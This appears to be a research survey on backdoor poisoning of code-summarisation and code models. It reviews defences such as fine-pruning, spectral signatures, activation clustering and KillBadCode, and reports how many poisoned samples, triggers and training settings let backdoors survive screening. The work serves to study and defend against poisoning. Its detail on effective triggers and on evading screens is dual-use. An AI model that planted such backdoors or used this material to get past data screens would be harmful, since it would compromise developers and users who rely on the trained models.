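| Attack | Before repair | Clean repair set, 3 epochs | Clean repair set, 10 epochs | Ten poisoned files, 3 epochs | Ten poisoned files, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 70% | 55% | 80% | 65% |
| Covert | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 80% | 67.5% |
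| TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 37.5% | 25% | 55% | 25% |

After ten epochs on a clean repair set, Simple and Covert still worked on more than half of the prompts. Removing 8% of the units gave similar results. The looser measure of success partly explains the contrast with the 2021 results, but a backdoor that works this often is still a serious problem.

The repair modestly reduced general quality. The share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt fell by 0.24 points to 4.85%, and the share solved within 50 attempts fell by 1.25 points to 13.21%, a loss of about two problems. The model poisoned by TrojanPuzzle lost the most, with its share solved within 50 attempts falling by 3.38 points. The repair also took a nontrivial amount of computation. The team had to re-evaluate the model each time they removed another 0.1% of the units, and ten epochs on 10,000 files meant processing 100,000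 files, more than one pass through the original fine-tuning set.

It is also doubtful how much of the improvement came from pruning. In a separate run, the team continued training on the poisoned data for ten epochs, and success rates for the same flaw fell to 45%, 50% and 17.5%. These rates are lower than those after the repair, but the separate run involved several times as much training. Longer training seems to weaken these backdoors by itself, for reasons the team could not explain.

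Later work on pruning has had similarly partial results. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares several ways to choose what to remove from a model that classifies ordinary text. After pruning, the backdoors still worked on roughly 30% to 38% of triggered inputs, compared with 35% to 42% after plain fine-tuning. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which proposes a different repair for models that generate text, uses pruning and fine-tuning only as baselines.

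After three epochs, the ten poisoned files had cancelled the repair's effect on all three attacks. After ten epochs, Simple and Covert still succeeded 10 and 15 points more often than with a clean repair set, while TrojanPuzzle succeeded no more often. Ten files in 10,000 is a poisoning rate of 0.1%, half the rate in the original training set. A repair set of 10,000 files drawn at random from that training set would contain about 20 poisoned files on average.

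## Spectral signatures: searching for outliers in a model's representations

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both rest on the theory that a model with a backdoor must encode the trigger somewhere in its representations. Neither requires code already known to be clean, as fine-pruning does, or some idea of the trigger or target output, as a text search does. Both worked poorly in the 2021 tests by Schuster and colleagues, but they are still the usual screens against which researchers compare new ones.

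### How the method scores a sample

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the method for models that sort images into labelled classes. It has six steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Pass every sample through the model's encoder, the part that turns an input into a vector (a list of numbers). CodeBERT, a small code model used in many of these studies, gives 768 numbers per sample.
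3. Subtract the average vector from each sample's vector, which centres the vectors on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.
5. Score each sample by how far it lies along that direction.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

The score is

score(*x*) = ((R(*x*) − R̄) · *v*)²

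where R(*x*) is the sample's vector, R̄ is the average vector and *v* is the main direction, with length 1. Squaring gives a high score to samples far from the average on either side.

Suppose the encoder gives two numbers per sample and there are five samples, one of which, E, is poisoned. The average vector is (4, 3).

| Sample | Vector | Centred vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | (−3, 1) | 9 |
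| B | (2, 1) | (−2, −2) | 4 |
| C | (3, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| D | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| E (poisoned) | (10, 3) | (6, 0) | 36 |

The centred vectors vary most in the first number, so *v* is (1, 0) and the score is the square of the first centred number. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many samples as they expect to be poisoned, to leave a margin for error. Someone who expects one poisoned sample here would therefore remove two, rounding up from 1.5. This removes the poisoned sample E but also the clean sample A.

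In the image tests, the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones with the target label. The screen usually found all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The screen didn't work on raw pixels, because the poisoned images stood out only in the trained model's representations.

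Tran and colleagues also proved that the screen will separate most poisoned samples from most clean ones if the averages of the two groups are at least *σ*√(6/*ε*) apart, where *ε* is the poisoning rate and *σ* is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. That gap is about 8 times *σ* at a poisoning rate of 10%, 24 times at 1% and 77 times at 0.1%. With 20 poisoned files among 80,000, as in the test by Gao and colleagues, it would be about 155 times *σ*. The screen can succeed with a smaller gap, but rare poison is hard to find this way because a few samples, even very unusual ones, barely affect the direction of greatest variation.

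Image classes also made the task easier because the screen could check one label at a time. The 250 poisoned images were about 5% of the images with the target label but only 0.5% of the whole training set. Training data for a model that writes code or summaries has no class labels, so the screen has to treat the entire set as one group.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a model on the suspect data and record the values that its last layer before the output produces for each sample. They then compress these to ten numbers per sample and use k-means to divide the samples with each label into two groups. K-means places two centres among the samples, assigns each sample to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until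 the groups stop changing.

K-means always produces two groups, even when every sample is clean, so the defender has to decide whether either one is poisoned. The simplest test is size, since clean data tended to split fairly evenly (70 to 30 at worst) while poisoned samples formed a small group. Another test is how cleanly the groups separate. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspect group and see whether it gave those samples their recorded labels, but each check requires training another model.

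The method caught nearly all the poison in image data and all of it in a set of film reviews, where poisoned samples made up at least 10% of the target class. At much lower rates, k-means probably wouldn't put the poison in its own group, because it could more easily split the samples by some large natural difference, such as function length.

### The first results on code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted spectral signatures to models that predict a function's name from its body. They found that one direction was often too few. A trigger made of several lines of code changes a sample's vector in more ways than a coloured pixel changes an image's, and the direction of greatest variation may reflect something harmless. They therefore measured each sample's distance from the average along the *k* strongest directions together:

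score(*x*) = √(((R(*x*) − R̄) · *v*₁)² + … + ((R(*x*) − R̄) · *v*ₖ)²)

With *k* = 1, this ranks samples exactly as the original formula does. They settled on *k* = 10, which found far more poisoned samples than *k* = 1 in several tests, although raising *k* did not always help.

They also had to choose between two sets of the model's internal numbers. The encoder's output is a single vector for the whole function, while the context vectors combine the parts of the input that the model draws on for each word of its answer. They tested both options on a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens and on code2seq, which reads paths through a program's syntax tree. The Java and Python training sets held about 490,000 and 408,000 functions.

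The table covers attacks whose target output was one fixed name. It gives the recall and, in brackets, the attack success rate after removal and retraining. The trigger was either the same line of dead code each time or a line generated at random from a set of rules.

| Model, language and trigger | 1% poisoned, encoder output | 1% poisoned, context vectors | 5% poisoned, encoder output | 5% poisoned, context vectors |
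|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, Java, fixed | 99.6% (0%) | 0% (99.9%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Sequence, Java, random | 3.9% (97.6%) | 0% (98.0%) | 99.9% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Sequence, Python, fixed | 100% (0%) | 56.6% (98.7%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Sequence, Python, random | 99.8% (0%) | 35.7% (93.5%) | 100% (0%) | 99.9% (0%) |
| code2seq, Java, fixed | 0% (92.2%) | 64.5% (88.6%) | 17.6% (97.8%) | 96.9% (2.2%) |
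| code2seq, Java, random | 0% (93.9%) | 34.2% (92.8%) | 6.0% (97.9%) | 96.0% (31.6%) |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, at least one of the two representations found 96% or more of the poison in every case. At 1%, the attack survived both representations in three of the six cases. The better representation also differed between the two models, and a defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't tell which representation is working.

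High recall did not always stop the attack. In the last row of the table, the screen caught 96% of roughly 26,000 poisoned functions, but the thousand or so that remained were enough for the attack to succeed 31.6% of the time.

Both models are obsolete. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the Java set contained about 5,000 poisoned functions, far more than an attacker would need for many backdoors.

### How far the usual settings are from the best

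Later studies of code models generally kept Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's settings, with *k* = 10 and a removal budget of 1.5 times the poisoning rate. In *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether other settings would work better. They poisoned a set of Python functions used for summarisation, with a fixed false sentence as the target output. Their triggers were fixed dead code, random dead code and an adaptive trigger that renames variables to suit the surrounding code. Before any screening, all three attacks succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs.

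The team tried seven values of *k* from 1 to 50, two encoders (CodeBERT and CodeT5, a similar small model) and removal budgets of 10% and 15% of the data. With three triggers and three poisoning rates, there were 252 combinations, which took 1,260 hours on NVIDIA A100 graphics processors. The table shows attack success after screening and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual settings | Best settings found |
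|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Random | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Random | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues count the usual settings as suboptimal in six of the nine cases, with an average gap of 41.67 percentage points. In one of those six, the usual and alternative settings both stopped the attack completely. Some of the improvement at a 5% poisoning rate may come simply from discarding more data, since the usual rule would remove 7.5% and the alternatives removed 10% or 15%.

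Higher poisoning rates were harder to defend against here, the opposite of the pattern in the 2020 results. One reason is that the attack succeeded every time even at a poisoning rate of 1%. A screen with 90% recall would still leave a poisoning rate of about 1% after a 10% attack.

The number of directions, *k*, mattered most at a 1% poisoning rate, where the attack success rate averaged 10.8% with *k* of 10 or more and 97.8% with *k* of 3 or less. The team recommends small values of *k* against higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, the attack success rate averaged 75.9% for small values and 82.2% for large ones, each with a margin of error of more than ten points.

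CodeBERT's representations worked somewhat better against the two dead-code triggers, and CodeT5's against the adaptive one. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78% to 67%. Most combinations of settings therefore left the attack largely intact, and the best ones were found by comparing results that a real defender would not have.

The same problem affects the team's proposal for choosing settings with less effort. In their tests, recall predicted attack success poorly, and the share of kept samples that were clean predicted it better. Both measures require knowing which samples are poisoned, so researchers who planted the poison can use them but a dataset builder can't.

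The team also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion weights, at a 1% poisoning rate. With the usual settings, the fixed and random triggers still worked every time after screening, and the adaptive one worked in 25% of tests. Raising *k* to 50 halved the success rates of the random and adaptive triggers but did nothing against the fixed one. The improvement may be due to chance, because for both triggers the share of poisoned samples among those kept was nearly the same at either value of *k*, at about 0.04%, or roughly 100 in a set of 250,000 functions.

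The team compared the adaptive-trigger samples that the screen caught with those it missed. The missed samples were longer on average with CodeBERT and shorter with CodeT5, so the scores seem to depend partly on ordinary properties of the code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen and colleagues found that samples containing naturally occurring triggers were hard to tell apart from clean samples because the two were so mixed together in the models' representations.

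### Poison without a trigger, and a comparison with Semgrep

Improta tested both screens and the static-analysis tool Semgrep on an attack that uses no trigger. The training data were 1,200 pairs of a short task description and Python code that performs the task. In the poisoned pairs, the description stays the same but an insecure version replaces the secure code. This is a hard test for screens that depend on a trigger leaving a trace, though strictly speaking the attack is not a backdoor.

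Improta fine-tuned CodeBERT and two newer models, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, at poisoning rates from 0% to 20%. Spectral signatures worked best on CodeT5+, the only model shown in the table. The false positive rates were calculated from the reported counts, precision and recall.

| Poisoning rate | Spectral signatures: recall | Spectral signatures: false positive rate | Semgrep: recall | Semgrep: false positive rate |
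|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 9% | 58% | 7% |
| 10% | 21% | 9% | 61% | 6% |
| 15% | 25% | 6% | 61% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 6% | 62% | 4% |

Spectral signatures flagged about 120 samples in most tests. Flagging 120 at random would catch about 10% of the poisoned samples, and on the other two models the method caught between 2% and 12%. Flagging only 120 samples also limits recall to 50% when 240 are poisoned. The choice of representation probably hurt detection too, because Improta used the output of the encoder, which processes the task description, and the attacker left that description unchanged.

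Activation clustering was erratic. Improta tested four versions, which wrongly flagged from about 1% to 61% of the samples in entirely clean data, depending on the version and the model. On poisoned data, recall occasionally reached 60% to 70%, but precision rarely exceeded 30% to 50%.

Semgrep did better because it examines the code itself and needs no trained model. At a poisoning rate of 5% it caught 35 of 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 of 1,140 clean ones. On clean data it flagged 91 of 1,200 samples, or 7.6%. In the earlier study by Improta and colleagues, security rules flagged only about 1% of the 4.4 million functions. The rate is probably higher here because every task in this smaller set was chosen for its connection to security.

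### Computing time, the removal budget and lost clean code

Both screens run every sample through an encoder, but training the encoder on the suspect data usually takes much longer. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) timed both screens with CodeBERT on four datasets. It also proposes a rival screen based on how natural the code looks. The recall and false positive rates below are averages over five attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 1%.

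| Task and training samples | Training the model | Spectral signatures: added time | Spectral signatures: recall / false positive rate | Activation clustering: added time | Activation clustering: recall / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection, 21,854 | 33 min | 3 min | 26.1% / 13.2% | 4 min | 27.2% / 26.2% |
| Finding duplicate code, 90,102 | 4 h 24 min | 3 min | 1.0% / 3.1% | 7 min | 22.8% / 34.1% |
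| Code search, 251,820 | 6 h 53 min | 49 min | 7.4% / 8.9% | 51 min | 16.8% / 26.8% |
| Code repair, 46,680 | 24 h 20 min | 26 min | 1.1% / 3.2% | 28 min | 55.0% / 31.1% |

Retraining after the screen roughly doubles the cost for a builder who would have trained the model anyway. On three of the four tasks, spectral signatures flagged a smaller share of the poisoned samples than of the clean ones, so discarding the same number of samples at random would have removed more of the poisoned ones.

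The code-search result is hard to reconcile with that of Le and colleagues, who stopped every 1% attack on CodeBERT in tests on Python functions from the same collection. The tasks and the details of the attacks differed. The figures in the table also come from a study that proposes a different screen, so they may understate what the method could achieve with careful tuning. Still, the disagreement is a problem for anyone relying on the method with untested data.

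Setting the removal budget requires guessing the poisoning rate. If a builder prepares for 5% and the true rate is 0.1%, the usual rule discards 7.5% of the data, nearly all of it clean. If the builder prepares for 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, the budget is 0.15% of the data, and even with a perfect ranking, the filter could remove only 15% of the poison.

Le and colleagues suggest a rough clue to the poisoning rate. Builders often set aside part of a dataset for testing, and if the dataset is poisoned, that part will contain poisoned samples too. The backdoored model scores perfectly on these, which inflates its overall score, so a result well above published ones could be a sign of poisoning. In their tests with the random trigger, BLEU rose from 17.5 for a clean model to 21.5 at a 5% poisoning rate and 25.6 at 10%. At 1% it was 18.0, too small a difference to notice.

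Discarding clean code did little measurable harm to the models in these studies. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found no loss of accuracy after removing up to 15% of the data, and Le and colleagues' best settings changed BLEU on clean inputs by about one point or less. But removing 10% to 15% of a dataset to eliminate a 1% attack wastes at least 9% to 14% of the clean code, and a screen that always removes a fixed share discards at least that much even when the dataset contains no poison.

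## Twenty poisoned functions in a public Java dataset

Most tests of spectral signatures on code used poisoning rates of at least 1%, which meant thousands of poisoned functions in the larger datasets. An outsider working through a single public repository could supply far fewer. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that 20 poisoned functions among 454,451 were enough to plant a backdoor, and that a common screen removed none of them. They presented the study at a software engineering conference in November 2025. The preprint had a different title but the same main figures.

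In the full dataset, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 14.1%, depending on the model and the trigger. The highest rate with 20 poisoned functions, 82.9%, came from a smaller set of 300,000.

### One repository's worth of poison

The dataset is the Java part of CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions from open-source repositories that researchers widely use to train and test code summarisers. Half of the repositories in it contribute at least 20 functions. An attacker who altered every function in a typical repository could supply about 20 poisoned samples if the dataset's builders collected that repository.

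The experiment did not reproduce this situation exactly, because Wang and colleagues picked the functions to poison at random. Twenty functions from one repository would share names, coding style and subject matter, and a model might link the target output to those features as well as to the trigger. The functions would also be easier to remove, since a builder who distrusted the repository could drop all 20 at once.

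The team fine-tuned three small pretrained code models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART), usually for ten epochs. The trigger was either a fixed line of dead code, a line generated from a set of rules, or text that a language model wrote to suit each function. Most tests used only 10,000 functions, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% meant one poisoned function.

### Success in 300,000 functions and in 454,451

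The table shows attack success rates with 20 poisoned functions.

| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 functions | CodeT5, 454,451 functions | CodeT5+, 300,000 functions | CodeT5+, 454,451 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 82.9% | 2.16% | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| Rule-generated | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| Model-written | under 2% | 0% | 49.4% | 0.02% |

PLBART is missing because 20 poisoned functions had no effect on it in any dataset of 100,000 to 300,000 functions. With the model-written trigger, CodeT5+ did much better than CodeT5 in the dataset of 300,000 functions, probably because CodeT5+ had written those triggers.

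In the full dataset, five of the six backdoors worked on fewer than 3% of triggered inputs, and the sixth worked on about one in seven. These rates still suggest that some of the models learned from the poison, since the false trigger rate stayed below 0.07% in the tests on up to 300,000 functions. But an attacker who wanted a reassuring summary of one particular piece of code would usually not get it.

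The results also vary in ways that dataset size can't explain. With the rule-generated trigger, CodeT5's attack success rate was about 10% at 250,000 functions and 51.8% at 300,000. More clean code should not strengthen a backdoor, so much of that gap is probably chance, and any single figure in the table could have been quite different in another run.

### The number of poisoned samples and their share

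The clearest evidence that the number of poisoned functions matters comes from two datasets with the same poisoning rate, 0.01%. With one poisoned function among 10,000, the attack never worked on CodeT5 or CodeT5+. With 20 among 200,000, it worked on both models with all three kinds of trigger.

In the sets of 10,000, the success rate of most backdoors rose from zero to over 80% as the number of poisoned functions increased from three to nine. Twenty were too few for a reliable backdoor in the full dataset, so the extra clean code offered some protection. There seems to be a threshold number of poisoned functions, which rises with the amount of clean data but much more slowly.

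*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) had hinted at this in models that learn from pictures and their captions. Attack success stayed almost constant as the training set grew, and the only statistically significant drop came with 75 poisoned samples in a set of more than a million.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more systematically on general language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In their best-known result, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model during pretraining at every model size they tried. Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the code-summariser tests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned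 samples the backdoor needed.

They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In one version, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Ninety samples make up 9%, 0.9% and 0.09% of those datasets.

For the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

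attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

Here *n* is the total number of samples and *b* is the number of poisoned ones. As *b* grows, 0.86^*b* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches a ceiling of 86%. The success rate stays the same in a larger dataset if 0.86^*b* falls by the same factor that the logarithm of *n* rises. Going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 raises the logarithm from 3 to 5, so the attacker needs log(3/5) ÷ log(0.86) more poisoned samples, which is between three and four. Other formulas might fit the data about as well, so this one only roughly describes the range tested.

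The code-summariser results fell much more steeply than such a formula would predict. Growing the dataset from 300,000 functions to 454,451 should have about the same effect as removing a fifth of one poisoned sample, yet CodeT5's success rate with the fixed trigger fell from 82.9% to 2.16%. The two studies used very different models and tasks, and Wang and colleagues made ten passes over the data while Souly and colleagues made one. If 20 functions were close to the threshold, a small change or chance could also have changed the result. Finding out whether the full dataset protects the model or only raises the threshold slightly would take repeated runs with 30 or 40 poisoned functions.

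Lower poisoning rates have weakened backdoors in other experiments too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage of training when the poisoning rate was 0.01% or lower. But a lower rate in a corpus of fixed size also means fewer poisoned documents, so a result like this can't separate the two explanations.

A low poisoning rate does not by itself show that a dataset is safe. Collecting more code dilutes the poison, but it may also bring in more repositories that an attacker controls.

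### Batch size

The batch size is the number of samples used to compute each update of the model's weights. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 1 by default. They note that developers with little graphics memory often have to use small batches, but they also chose this value because it made the attack most effective. The success rates in the table are therefore close to a worst case for the defender.

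Larger batches made the attack much less effective. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average attack success rate across all three models and all three triggers fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons. With a batch size of 1, each poisoned function gets its own weight update. In larger batches, several poisoned functions may share one update, and clean functions dilute their influence. At this poisoning rate, only the dilution can matter much. With ten poisoned functions among 10,000, two seldom land in the same batch of 32, so the model still makes nearly ten updates per epoch that involve poison. But each poisoned function is only one of the 32 samples behind its update.

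When poison is dense, it may matter more that poisoned samples share updates. In separate pretraining tests, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor.

Some of the protection from larger batches probably came from training the models less. Ten epochs on 10,000 functions give 100,000 updates at a batch size of 1 but about 3,130 at a batch size of 32. Larger batches also lowered summary quality. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ fell from about 19 on BLEU but stayed above 17, while PLBART fell from 18.3 to 2.7. PLBART had largely failed to learn to summarise code, so it is unlikely to have learned a backdoor from ten examples.

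Developers often raise the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, when they use larger batches. Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of doing so. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A developer who raised the learning rate along with the batch size might therefore lose some of the protection from larger batches.

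The Llama experiments, which all used a batch size of 32, also suggest that large batches only move the threshold. The fitted formula gives a success rate of about 11% for 10 poisoned samples among 10,000, not far from the result for code summarisers. For 30 among 100,000 it gives about 76%, even though the poisoning rate is lower. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* recommends larger batches as a precaution, and they may well help against very small amounts of poison. But a builder would have to check how much quality each model loses, and larger batches are not a substitute for screening.

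### Epochs and temperature

At low poisoning rates, the models needed several passes through the data to learn the backdoor. With five poisoned functions among 10,000, CodeT5 and PLBART gave the target output on an average of less than 0.01% of triggered inputs during the first three epochs, and the success rate rose after that. At a poisoning rate of 5%, one epoch was enough for a success rate above 99%.

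More training could also weaken the backdoor. The success rate of the fixed trigger on CodeT5+ fell from over 90% after four epochs to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues think the model had begun to memorise the five poisoned functions whole, and so no longer responded to the trigger in unfamiliar code. The TrojanPuzzle experiments showed a similar decline with longer training.

Because of this rise and fall, the number of epochs is hard to use as a defence. Stopping early would have kept some of these backdoors out, but stopping at four epochs would have left CodeT5+ at its most vulnerable. A builder who tests a model for suspected triggers after two epochs may also find nothing, then continue training on the same data and release a model with a working backdoor.

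Users of a finished model can change its temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks other words more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the success rates of the fixed and rule-generated triggers on CodeT5 when the poisoning rate was 0.05%. At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 5%, raising the temperature made almost no difference, and every attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time.

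A related setting, top-*k*, limits the choice to the *k* most likely words. Raising *k* from one to two produced about half of the reduction that Wang and colleagues saw when they raised it to 50, again at the lowest of the three poisoning rates. Both settings work by giving the model a chance to stray from the target output. They protect least against a strong backdoor, which makes the target output so much more likely than any other that the model seldom strays from it.

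### What the trigger leaves for a screen to find

The fixed trigger usually succeeded more often than either kind of varied trigger, and the rule-generated kind usually succeeded more often than the model-written kind. In one exception, with 8 poisoned functions among 10,000, the model-written trigger succeeded 71.1% of the time on CodeT5, compared with 51.4% for the fixed trigger. Model-written triggers activated by accident more often, with a false trigger rate of up to 1.2% on CodeT5 at a poisoning rate of 10%.

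The ranking is mildly good news for screening, because the kind of trigger that usually needs the fewest poisoned samples is also the easiest to search for. An attacker who varies the trigger to evade a search generally has to plant more poisoned samples.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether rare words make better triggers. They tried 96 words that each appeared in between 0.1% and 1% of the training functions, and trained a separate set of models for each. Rarer words tended to give higher success rates, but the correlations were only −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART, so rarity accounted for at most 16% of the variation in success. The correlation for CodeT5+ could easily be chance. Symbols that never occurred in the clean data beat the average success rate in 17 of 18 tests.

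The team concludes that rare words also reduce accidental activation, based on symbols absent from the clean data, which produced no false activations in 16 of 18 tests and one each in the other two. The test of the 96 words doesn't support this conclusion. The correlation between a word's frequency and the false trigger rate was slightly negative too, so accidental activation was a little more common with rarer words.

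*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* recommends that future screens inspect rare words and long passages first, since longer triggers were also more effective. Long repeated passages are a sensible place to start because ordinary code from unrelated projects seldom shares them. Rarity alone is much less useful. Words that occur only a few times make up most of the vocabulary in mined code, so flagging them all would flag a large part of the dataset.

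A more selective search could look for a rare word that repeatedly appears with the same docstring. Every poisoned function in these experiments had the same target output, so 20 otherwise unrelated functions shared one description. Some clean functions also share descriptions, especially short and routine ones, and an attacker could vary the wording. Wang and colleagues did not test this kind of search, which would not need a trained model or an estimate of the poisoning rate.

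### A screen with room for 30 functions

They tested only one screen, spectral signatures. They ruled out activation clustering because an earlier study found it caught less than 1.24% of the poison at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Three other methods, which look for the trigger inside each sample, were also unsuitable. One works only on models that choose between labels. Another looks for triggers only in code, so it would miss the model-written triggers, which were hidden in docstrings. The third may break the code when it deletes suspicious words.

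Wang and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, which is the usual practice. The screen could therefore remove 12 functions from a set of 10,000 with 8 poisoned, and 30 from a set of 300,000 with 20 poisoned. It caught none of the poisoned functions in either set. Eight poisoned functions among 10,000 were enough to give success rates above 90% on CodeT5+ with every trigger.

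This was a hard test. Choosing 12 functions at random would catch a poisoned one only about once in a hundred tries, so the screen did no worse than guessing when it found none. It could have ranked all 8 poisoned functions among the 100 most suspicious and still caught none. The result shows that the screen fails with its usual budget, but not whether a larger budget would have caught anything.

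On the larger set, raising the budget to the fixed 10% or 15% that Le and colleagues tried would mean discarding 30,000 or 45,000 functions in the hope of catching 20. They tested no poisoning rate below 1%, so it is uncertain whether even that would work.

Wang and colleagues report that the screen caught nothing in the larger set, but they also found it impractical to compute there, so it is unclear how much of the calculation they completed. A table comparing every function with every other would have 90 billion entries, but the same directions can be computed from a 768-by-768 table, with one row and one column for each number in a CodeBERT vector. The work then grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset. In the *Show Me Your Code!* tests, the screen itself took under an hour on a set nearly as large. Computing power is therefore a smaller problem for this screen than its failure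 to find the poison.

### Three thousand clean functions for twenty poisoned ones

Even a much better screen would face a difficulty that comes from how rare the poison is. Take a screen with a false positive rate of 1%, applied to 300,000 functions of which 20 are poisoned. It wrongly flags 1% of 299,980 clean functions, or about 3,000, and can catch at most 20 poisoned ones. Its precision is

precision = (recall × poisoned) ÷ (recall × poisoned + false positive rate × clean)

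which comes to 20 ÷ 3,020, or 0.66%, if the screen misses nothing. The next table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates, again assuming perfect recall, and adds the time one person would need to review the flagged functions at two minutes each.

| False positive rate | Clean functions flagged | Share of flagged functions that are poisoned | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
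| 10% | about 30,000 | 0.07% | 1,000 hours |
| 1% | about 3,000 | 0.66% | 101 hours |
| 0.1% | about 300 | 6.3% | 11 hours |
| 0.01% | about 30 | 40% | under 2 hours |

In the *Show Me Your Code!* comparison, spectral signatures and activation clustering both had average false positive rates of at least 3% on every task. For half of the functions it flags to be poisoned, a screen would need a false positive rate of about 0.0067%, the same as the poisoning rate.

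The number of clean functions flagged grows with the dataset, while the number of poisoned functions an attacker needs may hardly grow. In a set of 3 million functions, a false positive rate of 1% means flagging 30,000 clean functions to catch the same 20. Reviewing flagged code by hand therefore becomes less practical as datasets grow.

Discarding the flagged functions without looking at them takes much less work. It would remove 1% of the clean code in either dataset, far less than the share that Le and colleagues removed with little effect on summary quality. A builder with plenty of code could easily accept that loss. The 3,000 wrongly flagged functions are a much bigger obstacle for someone who wants to know whether an attack took place or which repository the poison came from.

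The screen might not have to catch every poisoned function either. In the sets of 10,000, the attack usually succeeded more than 80% of the time with nine poisoned functions and almost never with three, so a screen that caught six of the nine could have stopped it. In the tests by Le and colleagues, higher recall tended to go with a weaker backdoor after retraining at a 1% poisoning rate (a rank correlation of 0.86), but the link almost disappeared at 5% and 10%. An attacker who expected such a screen could plant 27 functions instead of nine, which a single repository could still supply.

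## KillBadCode: screening with a small language model trained on clean code

Spectral signatures and activation clustering can screen a dataset only after the builder has trained a full model on it. KillBadCode instead trains a very small language model on about 2,000 samples of trusted code, then looks for tokens in the suspect data that fit badly with the code around them. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, which introduced the method in 2025, reports that the method caught every poisoned sample in 20 tests. Later studies, some of which share authors with that paper, found kinds of poison that it mostly missed.

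### Finding tokens that do not fit

Programmers write repetitive code, so a simple model can often predict the next token from the last few. An n-gram model does this by counting how often each sequence of *n* tokens occurs in its training code. KillBadCode uses sequences of four, so it predicts each token from the three before it. A trigger inserted with little regard for the surrounding code gets a low probability and makes the next few tokens harder to predict.

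The measure of predictability is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | the three tokens before it)

*N* is the number of tokens in the sample, and the sum runs over all of them. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 8 means predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as guessing among eight equally likely options.

The method has five steps:

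1. Train the n-gram model on the clean samples.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of each suspect sample.
3. Delete one token at a time and compute it again. If the cross-entropy falls, record the token and the size of the fall.
4. Add up the falls for each token across the whole dataset.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers, and discard every sample that contains one.

The last step discards whole samples because deleting only the trigger would leave the attacker's false answer in the training data.

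Suppose a simplified model predicts each token from only the one before it. It assigns a probability of 1/2 (1 bit) to each token in a familiar position and 1/32 (5 bits) to each token in an unfamiliar one.

| Line of code | Bits for each token | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| total = price + tax | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| total = price teapot + tax | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1 | 2.33 | 5.0 |
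| total = teapot + tax | 1, 1, 5, 5, 1 | 2.60 | 6.1 |

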